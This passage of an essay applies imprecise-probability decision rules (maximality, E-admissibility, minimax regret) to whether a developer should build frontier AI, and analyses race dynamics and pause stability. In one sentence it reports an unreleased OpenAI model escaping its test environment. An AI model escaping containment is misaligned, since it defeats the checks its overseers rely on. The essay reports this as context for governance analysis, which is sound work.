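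Weatherson shows that the Hurwicz rule also violates Restricted Conglomerability, whatever the weight. In his example, one bet is worth exactly 35 cents and another exactly 40, so the person prefers the second. But whichever of two things the person then learns, the first bet's lowest and highest expected values will each be 10 cents above the second's, so the person will certainly prefer the first bet later. He admits that the example is artificial and that the rule might still serve people who want a workable rule that is usually right.

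Minimax regret, which Savage proposed as an alternative to Wald's rule, doesn't need a weight. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty*, give a version for credal sets. The regret of an option f is the most that the person could gain, in expected value, by switching to another option g:

the maximum of Eₚ(g − f) over all p in P and all other options g.

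The rule selects the option with the smallest maximum regret. Compared with Proceed at p = 0.02, the maximum regret is 4.48 for Stage and 8 for Hold. For Proceed it is 20, compared with Hold at p = 0.30. The rule therefore selects Stage. Both ends of the range of p affect the choice, so a developer that holds back has to count the benefits it may have given up.

But regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose the developer could also spend its money on something worth −6 at p = 0.02 and +6 at p = 0.30, such as defences against similar technologies. The largest regret for this fifth option is 14, so the rule doesn't select it. Adding it still raises the largest regret for Stage to 9.2, because at p = 0.30 the developer could have had +6 instead of −3.2. The largest regret for Hold remains 8, so the rule now selects Hold. A developer could therefore change which option the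 rule selects by adding one it doesn't intend to take.

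## Ruling out only what is worse on every probability (maximality and E-admissibility)

Γ-maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret normally select one option, however little the developer knows. Maximality and E-admissibility exclude only the options that the evidence counts against, so they may leave a developer with several options and no instruction about which to take.

### Three tests for excluding an option

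Maximality permits an option f unless there is another option g such that

Eₚ(g) > Eₚ(f) for every p in P.

The statistician Peter Walley gave the rule this name, and *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* traces the idea to the economist Amartya Sen in 1970. E-admissibility is mainly the work of Isaac Levi, and the E stands for "expectation". It permits f only if there is at least one p in P such that

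Eₚ(f) ≥ Eₚ(g) for every other option g.

The difference is easier to see if we picture the credal set as a committee, with each member holding one of its probability functions. Maximality permits an option if, for each rival, some member rates the option at least as highly as that rival. This can be a different member for each rival. E-admissibility requires a single member who rates the option at least as highly as every rival. If there are only two options, each has only one rival, so the rules agree.

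Interval dominance is weaker than both maximality and E-admissibility. It excludes an option f only if the lowest expected value of some other option g is above the highest expected value of f. These two values can come from different probabilities, so interval dominance keeps some options that are worse than another option on every probability. It is quicker to apply, though. By Troffaes's count, 100 options require 200 calculations of lower and upper expected values under interval dominance and 9,900 under maximality.

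The three rules give different results in Troffaes's coin example. The coin lands heads with a probability between 28 and 70 per cent, and the player chooses one of six bets.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value | Permitted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | all three rules |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | all three rules |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | all three rules |
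| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | none |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | interval dominance and maximality |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | interval dominance only |

Bet 4 is worth at most 2.30, so the guaranteed 2.35 excludes it even under interval dominance. Bet 6's range overlaps with all the others, but bet 6 is better than bet 1 only if the probability of heads is above 75 per cent, which the evidence rules out.

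Maximality permits bet 5, which Γ-maximin selects, but E-admissibility forbids it. Bet 2 has a higher expected value than bet 5 if the probability of heads is below about 41 per cent, and bet 3 does if it is above 35 per cent. Some bet is therefore always better than bet 5, but no single bet is better across the whole range. Troffaes points out that a player could also take bet 2 with a probability of 20 per cent and bet 3 with a probability of 80 per cent. This lottery has an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so its only disadvantage compared with bet 5's sure 2.35 is that the player doesn't know exactly what they will get.

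### Scale back as a poor compromise

In the running example, interval dominance excludes nothing, because the highest of the lower expected values is Hold's 0 and every other option has an upper expected value above 0. Maximality also permits all four options, because in every pair the better option depends on where p is in the developer's range of 0.02 to 0.30. The ranking of Scale back and Stage reverses at about 0.056, and the rankings of the other pairs reverse between about 0.079 and 0.167.

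E-admissibility permits Proceed, Stage and Hold but excludes Scale back, which is not best at any p. Proceed is better than Scale back when p is below 0.10, and Hold is better than Scale back when p is above 0.10. At exactly 0.10, those three options are all worth zero, but Stage is worth 1.6.

A lottery also does better than Scale back. If the developer tosses a fair coin between Proceed and Stage, the expected value is

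½ × (10 − 100p) + ½ × (4 − 24p) = 7 − 62p,

compared with 6 − 60p for Scale back. The lottery is ahead by 1 − 2p, which is 0.96 at the lower end of the range and 0.40 at the upper end. The coin doesn't have to be fair. Any lottery that gives Proceed a chance between about 29 and 52 per cent is better than Scale back across the whole range.

Scale back puts nine units at risk for every unit of possible gain, the same ratio as Proceed, whereas Stage puts only five at risk. Many developers might choose Scale back because it looks moderate, but a developer that wants a compromise would do better to combine full-scale release for some uses with staged release for others. Assuming the payoffs simply add up, an even split brings +7 if things go well and −55 in a catastrophe, with no need to toss a coin. Once that option is available, maximality excludes Scale back too.

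This result depends on the assumption that benefits shrink in proportion to scale. Suppose instead that the most valuable uses come first, so that 60 per cent of the scale brings 75 per cent of the benefit. Scale back is then worth 7.5 − 61.5p. It is the best option when p is between about 0.065 and 0.093, so E-admissibility permits it. A company that defends a smaller release as a compromise should therefore be able to explain why the part it gives up has a worse ratio of benefit to danger than the part it keeps.

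### Mogensen's argument about charities

Mogensen uses maximality to question some rankings that many people find obvious. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation could save the life of a child under five for about $4,500. Someone who wants to do the most good would seem to have a clear reason to prefer the malaria charity. Mogensen's argument that they need not prefer it has four premises:

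1. Almost all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their effects over the very long run.
2. The evidence about those effects supports a set of probability functions, not a single one.
3. At least one function in the set gives the donation to Make-A-Wish a higher expected value.
4. A person should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every function in the set.

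The third premise is the hardest to establish. When fewer children die, the population may grow, or parents may respond by having fewer children, and Mogensen cites studies with conflicting findings about which effect is larger. A larger population might produce more inventions or strain the environment more. Any of these changes could slightly alter the chance that humanity dies out. Mogensen cites a calculation by Bostrom in which reducing that chance by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, so an effect too small to detect could outweigh all the lives the nets save. Mogensen admits he can't prove that a rational person's credences must be spread this widely, and he relies partly on intuition.

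He claims only that maximality is too plausible to rule out. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct, but he can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain we are.

The same argument applies to frontier AI. If some probability functions in the set favour building it and others favour stopping, maximality requires neither, so it can't support a company's claim that it ought to build or a campaigner's claim that the company ought to stop. *A note against the maximality rule* (2026) gives a similar example, in which someone puts the probability that a pause in AI development would reduce extinction risk between 0.45 and 0.65. Maximality then permits this person to support a pause, oppose it or ignore the question.

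The argument needs weaker assumptions for AI than for charities. For charities, Mogensen has to show that remote and tiny effects could outweigh a clear immediate benefit. Frontier AI could bring both the hoped-for cures and the feared catastrophe within decades, so a developer that ignored everything after 2100 could still find it indeterminate whether development would do more good than harm in expectation.

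This also makes the AI version harder to dismiss as excessive doubt. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) compares worries about cluelessness with radical scepticism, such as doubts about whether the external world exists, and warns against giving up every belief that we can't prove to a sceptic's satisfaction. The comparison has some force against the idea that a bed net might doom humanity, but less against a developer's doubts about frontier AI, because informed people disagree about whether to expect a catastrophe and have given specific reasons on both sides. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* makes a more modest complaint, that Mogensen never directly argues that maximality is better than trusting one's intuitions.

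### Small improvements and sudden changes

The philosopher Caspar Hare (2010) describes a lack of preference between A and B as "insensitive to mild sweetening" if it persists when either option is slightly improved, even though you would prefer the improved version of that option to the original.

An indeterminate sign stays indeterminate after small improvements, so maximality produces this pattern whenever the sign is indeterminate. Larger improvements settle the choice. Proceed would exclude Hold if it were improved by about 20 units, and Hold would exclude Proceed if it were improved by about 8.

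A puzzle that grew out of Hare's work concerns cases where chance decides which option you get. Suppose a fair coin will determine whether the developer proceeds or holds. Under one contract, heads means Proceed and tails means Hold. Under the other, heads means Hold and tails means Proceed, and the developer receives an extra half unit either way. However the coin lands, the developer will have no preference between what the two contracts provide. But both contracts give an even chance of each option, and only the second adds a bonus, so it seems foolish to turn the bonus down. Maximality also rules out the first contract, because it is worth 5 − 50p and the second is worth 5.5 − 50p, which is higher for every p. It does so even though it lets the developer ignore the same bonus when choosing directly between Proceed and Hold.

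Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, thinks that maximality ignores too much. Suppose an option's expected value, compared with doing nothing, could be anywhere from a tiny loss to a gain of a million. Maximality still permits doing nothing, because the option is slightly worse on one probability function. If a little more evidence turns the tiny loss into a tiny gain, maximality forbids doing nothing. In the running example, with the lower end of the range at 0.02, the developer may hold if the upper end is 0.17, where Stage is worth −0.08. If the upper end is 0.16, Stage is worth +0.16 there and the developer may not hold. Lewis similarly complains that one member of the set can prevent a verdict, but Vinding adds that this member is often at the edge of the range, where the case for including it is weakest.

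Vinding proposes that an option can be better than another to some degree. One simple measure, for an option whose expected value compared with doing nothing runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, is

(l + u)/(u − l).

It approaches 1 as the possible loss shrinks to zero and −1 as the possible gain does. In the running example it is about +0.05 for Stage and −0.43 for both Proceed and Scale back. The developer would have a very slight reason to prefer Stage to Hold and a stronger reason to prefer Hold to Proceed.

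The measure avoids sudden changes, but its sign depends only on the midpoint between l and u. In this example, that is the expected value at p = 0.16, so the developer is again relying on a midpoint that is hard to justify. Jesse Clifton, who judged Vinding's essay in a competition, pointed out that when a version of the measure compares two options directly, adding the same background consequences to both can reverse the comparison. Vinding presents the formula only as an illustration, and his criticism of maximality doesn't depend on it.

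### The dispute over options that are best on no probability

The competition was part of the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), an online event in August for criticism of a series of posts by Anthony DiGiovanni. DiGiovanni goes further than Mogensen, arguing that we understand the possible consequences of our actions so coarsely that impartial concern for everyone affected doesn't justify preferring any action to any other. Of the 76 essays entered, Elliott Thornley's reply, which was based on lotteries, won first prize (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026).

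The reply uses a theorem that Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, including Levi, proved in 2003 in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. The theorem applies when the credal set is convex and includes its end points. If an option is not best on any probability function in the set, then some lottery over options that are each best on at least one function is better than it on every function. The reason can be seen in a game where nature picks p, the developer picks an option, and the developer's score is how much better that option is than Scale back. Scale back is not best on any p, so whichever p nature picks, some option gives the developer a positive score. If the list of options is finite, the minimax theorem then guarantees that a single lottery has a positive expected score against every p.

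It follows that maximality and E-admissibility permit the same options if the developer can choose any lottery. They differ only when some lotteries are unavailable or the developer doesn't count them as options.

Thornley argues that anyone who accepts credal sets should prefer one lottery to another if it is better on every probability function in the set. Some preferences are therefore justified, contrary to DiGiovanni's conclusion. Thornley advises avoiding options that are best on no function and choosing one that is the sole best option on at least one. A person can find such an option by writing down the single probability they would give if forced to, then maximising expected value. If the developer wrote down 0.10, it would choose Stage.

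Clifton, who judged the competition with Mogensen and DiGiovanni, liked the argument but called being best on one probability function "a very thin form of support". For example, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one probability distribution and terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. This seems right, since Proceed is the single best option at p = 0.02 but is worth −20 at p = 0.30, the worst of the four. A developer that finds such an option knows that no alternative is better on every probability, but not how bad the option might be.

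Clifton also doubted that people must prefer the lottery. When the coin lands, the developer will have to choose Proceed or Stage, and neither is better than Scale back on every probability, so the preference for the lottery over Scale back disappears. But the preference for the contract with the bonus disappears in the same way, and that preference is very hard to give up. The cases differ slightly, because the bonus improves each thing the developer might get, whereas the lottery swaps Scale back for something different. Still, someone who rejects the lottery needs a better reason than that the preference won't last.

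Clifton also doubted whether people can tell which options aren't best on any function. Thornley suggests comparing an option with its near neighbours, such as releasing a technology at 59, 60 and 61 per cent of full scale. In the running example, 61 per cent is better than 60 if p is below 0.10, and 59 per cent is better if p is above it, so 60 per cent is never the sole best choice. That isn't enough to exclude it, because every scale of release is worth zero at exactly 0.10. If Stage didn't exist, 60 per cent would tie for best there, and no lottery over the remaining options would be better on every probability. Scale back is excluded by Stage rather than by its near neighbours, so a developer that looks only at small variations on its plan could miss the option that rules it out.

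The judges said that the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds.

### Adding an option

E-admissibility can exclude an option that it would permit against each rival alone. If the developer had to choose between Scale back and any one of the other three options, the rule would permit Scale back. It excludes Scale back once Proceed and Stage are both available, because Proceed is better than Scale back when p is below 0.10 and Stage is better when p is above about 0.056. Mogensen considers this a drawback because he thinks a person's preference between two options should not depend on what else is available. Schervish and colleagues consider it informative, because comparing all the options together can distinguish between credal sets that pairwise comparisons cannot.

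*A note against the maximality rule* also objects that maximality reduces a range to its two end points. This is true in the running example, where maximality would permit the same four options if the credal set contained only p = 0.02 and p = 0.30. E-admissibility would exclude Stage if the set contained only those two points, because Proceed is best at 0.02 and Hold is best at 0.30. With the full range it permits Stage, which is best in the middle. The essay's further claim, that maximality treats a wide range like even odds, is mistaken. At even odds a person is indifferent, so any small bonus would settle the choice, which it need not do under maximality.

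Adding an option can also change which of the existing options maximality permits. Suppose the developer could hold back and publish safety research worth +1 whatever the value of p. The rule previously permitted both Hold and Proceed, but it now excludes Hold. This should not trouble anyone, because the developer has found a better way of holding back.

E-admissibility no longer permits Hold if the developer can spend its money on the defences described earlier, which are worth −6 at p = 0.02 and +6 at p = 0.30. Their expected value rises linearly with p and is positive above 0.16, while Stage has a positive expected value below about 0.167. At every p, therefore, at least one of the two options is better than Hold. Under minimax regret, by contrast, adding the same defences led the developer to choose Hold. Maximality permits Hold with or without the defences, because neither they nor Stage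 are better than Hold across the whole range of p.

Mogensen describes the same pattern among charities. If bed nets do badly on a probability function because they increase the population, family planning probably does even better on that function than granting wishes. E-admissibility might then forbid the donation to Make-A-Wish, because on each function where the nets do badly, some other option does better than Make-A-Wish. A developer therefore has reason to consider alternatives to building besides doing nothing. If AI is as dangerous as the pessimistic end of the range implies, defensive work or support for regulation may be better than doing nothing. But Mogensen warns that many sensible-looking projects have no effect or make things worse, so the developer would need evidence that the defensive work would succeed.

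### Avoiding ambiguity

Mogensen also objects that E-admissibility is too strict with people who avoid ambiguity. In Ellsberg's urn, the popular bets are on red and on "black or yellow". No probability function gives both bets a higher expected value than their alternatives, so Mogensen concludes that E-admissibility rules out this pattern of choices, while maximality allows it.

The urn isn't the clearest test, though. If exactly 30 of the balls are black, the bets in each pair are worth the same, so both popular choices are as good as the alternatives on one function in the set. E-admissibility therefore permits people to make both choices. Neither E-admissibility nor maximality gives them a reason for a strict preference, because some functions in the set favor one bet in each pair and others favor the other.

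In an example from Schervish and colleagues, E-admissibility forbids the cautious choice. One bet pays 1 if an event happens, another pays 1 if it doesn't, and a third pays 0.4 either way. The event's probability is between 0.25 and 0.75. Γ-maximin selects the sure 0.4 because the expected payoff of each of the other bets could be as low as 0.25. Maximality permits all three. E-admissibility excludes the sure payment because, whatever the probability, one of the other bets has an expected payoff of at least 0.5.

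Someone who can toss a coin has little reason to object to E-admissibility here. Choosing between the two uncertain bets at random gives an even chance of winning 1 whether or not the event happens, so the choice is worth 0.5 with no ambiguity. Without the coin, E-admissibility forces a cautious person to bet on one side of a question they know very little about. A developer choosing between designs based on two rival safety theories, and unable to divide its budget between them, might reasonably want a dependable third design that is slightly worse than the better of the two, but only maximality permits that choice.

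### How much guidance the rules give

A developer deciding whether to build frontier AI might feel that it has learned nothing if maximality permits it to proceed, stage the release or hold off. DiGiovanni accepts in *Should you go with your best guess?* that maximality permits a very wide variety of actions when beliefs are severely indeterminate. But he attributes this to the ambition to weigh every consequence for everyone rather than to the decision rule, and adds that an unwelcome result is no reason to change our beliefs. This is a fair reply to someone choosing between charities, who can fall back on more limited aims, but it is less helpful to a developer whose more limited aims might include profit.

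Both rules still exclude some options. Suppose the developer could save 0.1 units by leaving out a safeguard, which would raise Stage's loss in a catastrophe from 20 to 50. This version is worth 4.1 − 54.1p, less than Stage at every p in the range, so both rules forbid it. Being unsure whether to build a technology therefore doesn't justify building it carelessly. The rules also show which evidence would settle whether to build it.

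| Range of p | Maximality permits | E-admissibility permits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.30 | all four | Proceed, Stage, Hold |
| 0.02 to 0.15 | Proceed, Scale back, Stage | Proceed, Stage |
| 0.02 to 0.09 | Proceed, Stage | Proceed, Stage |
| 0.02 to 0.07 | Proceed | Proceed |
| 0.12 to 0.30 | Stage, Hold | Stage, Hold |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | Hold | Hold |

Under both rules, narrowing the range can remove options from the permitted set but never add any. Γ-maximin can permit a new option when the range narrows. It selects Hold for the range 0.02 to 0.30, but would switch to Stage if the developer learned that p was at most 0.15.

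Schervish and colleagues also show that neither rule leads people into a guaranteed loss by accepting a series of bets that each look favourable. (Both rules can, however, permit someone to turn down two bets that together guarantee a gain, a problem due to Elga that arises when people make decisions in sequence.)

If several options remain, the developer can apply a second rule to them. Levi's theory applies E-admissibility first and then considers other things, such as how much security each remaining option provides. For Troffaes's coin, a player who picks the E-admissible bet with the highest minimum expected value will choose bet 3 from the three that remain, whereas Γ-maximin selects the sure payment from the full list. In the running example, the same procedure leads the developer to Hold. A different second rule could lead it to Stage or Proceed, so the developer should say which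 rule it is using and why. Even then, showing that a choice is permitted doesn't justify it to the people at risk.

*Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill 2016) offers a more systematic approach, in which a person's preferences are indeterminate only when their confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes. One way to choose in such cases is to rely only on beliefs the person holds with enough confidence. A developer might be confident enough that p is between 0.05 and 0.12 to rely on that range for a small trial, but want to use the full range of 0.02 to 0.30 for a worldwide release. If the trial had the same payoffs as Stage on a much smaller scale, it would be better than holding back on every probability in the narrower range, and the developer could run it while the larger decision remained indeterminate. This works only if the trial is low-stakes, which the developer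 can't assume if a catastrophe could start during the trial and spread beyond it.

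## What happens if one developer abstains

All the calculations so far have given Hold a value of zero, on the assumption that nobody builds the technology if this developer doesn't. AI companies usually assume that someone else will. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic calls its work "a calculated bet" and argues that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. On this assumption, if the developer holds, someone less careful builds the technology. Proceeding may be better than that even if it is worse than nobody building it.

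### A rival in the running example

Suppose that if the developer holds back, a rival builds the same technology at full scale with probability r, and that the rival's version is 20 per cent more likely to end in catastrophe. The rival's version is worth 10 × (1 − 1.2p) − 90 × 1.2p = 10 − 120p, so Hold is now worth r(10 − 120p) instead of zero. Suppose also that the rival stays out if the developer proceeds. The gain from proceeding instead of holding is then

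(10 − 100p) − r(10 − 120p) = 10(1 − r) − p(100 − 120r).

| Chance that a rival builds (r) | Gain from proceeding at p = 0.02 | Gain at p = 0.30 | Γ-maximin selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +8 | −20 | Hold |
| 0.5 | +4.2 | −7 | Hold |
| 0.8 | +1.92 | +0.8 | Proceed |
| 0.9 | +1.16 | +3.4 | Proceed |
| 1 | +0.4 | +6 | Proceed |

When r is above about 0.77, the gain is positive for every p from 0.02 to 0.30, so maximality excludes Hold. Γ-maximin also favours Proceed, because the worst expected value of holding, −26r, is below −20. At r = 0.5, the sign of the gain depends on p, and Γ-maximin selects Hold. A developer with a high r knows no more about the technology than one with a low r, and proceeding could still be worth −20, but holding would then be worse.

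If all the developers abstained together, nobody would build the technology and the alternative would be worth zero again. The sign for the group is therefore indeterminate whatever r is. When r is 0.9 and p is 0.30, each developer does 3.4 units better by proceeding than by abstaining alone, yet the result is 20 units worse than if everyone had abstained. When p is 0.02, the result is 8 units better. "Better us than them" can thus be true, and give a developer a clear reason to build the technology, even when nobody can tell whether it will do more good than harm.

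The developer is also unlikely to know r. If the evidence allows any r from 0.5 to 1, the gain from proceeding runs from −7 to +6, so the single developer no longer has a clear answer, and maximality permits both options. Γ-maximin still selects Proceed, because the worst case for holding is a rival that is certain to build. Minimax regret narrowly selects Hold, whose largest regret is 6, against 7 for Proceed. A developer that wants to go ahead therefore benefits from being pessimistic about rivals, and it should have to defend the lower end of its range for r as carefully as the upper end of its range for p.

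A high r doesn't determine how fast to go, either. If a staged release also keeps the rival out, Stage is worth 4 − 24p as before and is better than Proceed when p is above about 0.079. Suppose instead that the rival overtakes a staged release with probability q, and that the rival's results then replace the developer's. The worst expected value of Stage is then −3.2(1 − q) − 26q, which is still better than −20 unless q is above about 0.74. A company that cites its rivals to justify full speed needs to show that caution would let them win, and this is harder than showing that it has rivals.

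### Whether a rival would build it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". These two harms mostly arise at different values of r. Humanity loses the benefits if nobody else builds AI, while authoritarian powers gain from the developer's absence only if they build it. A developer that counts both harms in full is using two baselines at once.

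There is some evidence that r is high. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, describes countries as having a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Critics of a ban on superintelligence have pointed to Alibaba. Its chief executive announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after campaigners called for the ban in October 2025.

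But rivals might not behave as they do now if one of the leading companies stopped racing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that no particular AI future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable to build. He also points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow.

One leading company held back for a while in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites, as a reason, early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. By 11 September OpenAI had launched Astra. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie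 promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was by then discussing a voluntary pause with rival companies, though agreement might be difficult. The episode shows that a company can slow down without leaving the race. It is little evidence about r, because rivals had no reason to think that OpenAI was giving up.

The rival's timing also matters. If the developer's risk today is p and safety research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, a rival that starts 20 per cent more dangerous but builds two years later has a risk of 1.2 × 0.9² × p, or about 0.97p, which is slightly lower than the developer's. This comparison leaves out the delay in benefits, but a developer can't assume that a rival would build the technology now, and less safely, just because someone will build it eventually.

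### Whether the rival would be less careful

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival is 20 per cent more likely to cause a catastrophe. If the figure were 50 per cent, proceeding would be better across the whole range once r was above 0.57. If the rival were exactly as careful as the developer, the gain from proceeding would be (1 − r)(10 − 100p). For any r below 1, the sign of that gain is as uncertain as before, so a likely rival would reduce what is at stake in the decision without making it clearer which choice is better.

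Developers are poorly placed to judge whether they are safer than their rivals, since each sees its own precautions in detail and its rivals' only from outside. Tan (2026) observes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified speed on the grounds that they would be safer than the alternatives. If two companies each think the other is 20 per cent more dangerous, at least one of them is wrong, but both will proceed.

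Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, makes the comparison somewhat easier to check. An earlier version committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Anthropic has abandoned that approach, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. It says this situation has not yet arisen.

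When Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high but relies on its own share being relatively small, it now has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how much the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and a separate trust have to approve the report. Anthropic defines this reasoning as accounting for the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems. But the company also needs to show that those risks are unavoidable, especially when it is one of the few organisations that could help others avoid them.

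The policy also makes some of Anthropic's promises depend on its rivals. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, roughly one that could automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will also delay if necessary to match them. A company that put r at 0.5 would not have clear evidence that it was alone, so the first promise wouldn't apply, although it should hold under Γ-maximin. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

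### Whether taking part makes the race worse

The argument so far takes the rival's existence as given, whatever the developer does. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic more than makes up for this through what he calls a race to the top, in which rivals copy good practices to compete for staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that even its best practices are far from good enough.

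A small acceleration would be enough to undo the case for proceeding. Suppose the race leaves the developer less time for safety work, so that its risk rises from p to (1 + a)p. At r = 0.9, the sign becomes indeterminate again if a is above about 0.11. At r = 1, proceeding is worse than holding at every probability if a is above 0.2, because the developer is then more dangerous than the rival it was meant to replace.

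The example also favoured the developer by assuming that the rival stays out. OpenAI counts competition as a benefit, partly because it helps prevent a concentration of power, but a company that wants several developers at the frontier can't also assume that it is taking someone's place. If p is 0.10 and the rival builds regardless, the chance of catastrophe from the rival alone is 12 per cent. If both build and their risks are independent, it is 1 − 0.90 × 0.88, or 20.8 per cent. To bring the total back to 12 per cent, the developer would have to set an example that cut the rival's risk from 12 per cent to about 2. The cut could be smaller if the same unsolved problem would cause both systems to fail, since a second system then adds less danger. Amodei claims that Anthropic reduces the overall risk compared with a world without it. That claim needs evidence about how far the risk falls,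 and his stories about recruits show only that practices spread.

Bad examples can also spread. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes the company's honesty about what it can't promise alone, but worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, Anthropic's fear of careless rivals will have helped to make other developers less careful.

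### When a pause is stable

Each developer's r therefore depends partly on what the others expect it to do. Game theorists model this by looking for stable combinations of choices, in which no player would do better by changing only its own choice.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause. (Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition.) A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if the other wins safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Both get −C in a catastrophe. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a winner that paused has none. Racing improves a state's chance of winning against one that pauses, but by less when σ, the uncertainty about the contest's outcome, is higher.

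For two equally capable states, the chance of winning is one half if both make the same choice. If s is the probability that a racing winner avoids catastrophe and B = (1 − s)/σ is the speed advantage from racing, a state does at least as well by pausing alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B)) / (2(1 − s)) − 1.

It does at least as well by pausing against a racing rival if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1) / (2(1 − s)) − 1.

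The table gives these thresholds under several assumptions. The first three rows use the 15 per cent risk, and the last two apply the same formulas to the ends of the developer's range.

| Risk from racing | Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pause if the rival pauses when C is above | Pause even if the rival races when C is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 15% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
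| 15% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 2% | 1 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 21.3 |

Both states race below the lower threshold and pause above the higher one. Between the two thresholds, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. Greater uncertainty about who would win lowers both thresholds, because cutting corners is then less likely to bring victory. So does a smaller prize for winning.

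The outcome can be different when one state is ahead. If W = 1, σ = 0.1 and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both states make the same choice, the leader will pause even against a racing rival once C is above about 1.4. The laggard will race against a pausing leader unless C is above about 3.6. For values of C between these, the leader responsibly pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it, which is what Anthropic fears.

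The model favors moratoria by assuming that a mutual pause removes all the danger and that one of the states still wins superintelligence afterwards. A real pause might end with the safety problem unsolved. The model also treats each state as a single actor and ends the contest when one side succeeds. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain, and that uncertainty about how far ahead a rival is would make it easier.

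### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion by starting later, when the race is under way and the rival is about to deploy. Let π be the probability that the system is safe, V the value of the prize, S the share that goes to whoever comes second, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player, and I the cost of deploying. The payoffs are

first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

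second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The cost of catastrophe, D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Each player prefers to be first once the prize, V, is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. With invented figures of π = 0.9, I = 1, D = 90 and S = 0, this threshold is 1.1, but deployment has a positive expected value for the player only if the prize is above 11.1. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Raising D to 900 moves the upper threshold to about 101 and leaves the lower one unchanged. With D at 90, a planner who counted the harm to both players would wait for a prize of 21.1.

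A developer that believes its system is safer than its rival's has an even stronger reason to deploy first. If the rival's system is 20 per cent more likely to cause a catastrophe, deploying first avoids an expected loss of 90 × 0.02 = 1.8, which is more than the cost of deploying. The developer would then deploy even if the prize were zero. The people most worried about catastrophe therefore have the strongest reason to hurry if they also distrust their rivals.

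The cancellation holds only if the rival is certain to deploy (r = 1). If the rival deploys with probability r and otherwise nobody deploys, the term (1 − r)(1 − π)D remains. With the same figures, the prize needed to justify deploying first rises from 1.1 to 2.1 at r = 0.9 and to 6.1 at r = 0.5. Deterrence therefore returns once a player thinks its rival might also hold back. Tan contrasts his result with a model from the research organisation RAND by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. In that model, players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

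In Tan's account, information about rivals can make the race safer or more dangerous. Reliable monitoring that shows a rival to be far behind lets the leader take its time. If it shows that the leader is about to succeed, the laggard may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Sharing the prize would reduce that temptation, but on the figures above the loser would need about 47 per cent of it for the players to act as the planner would.

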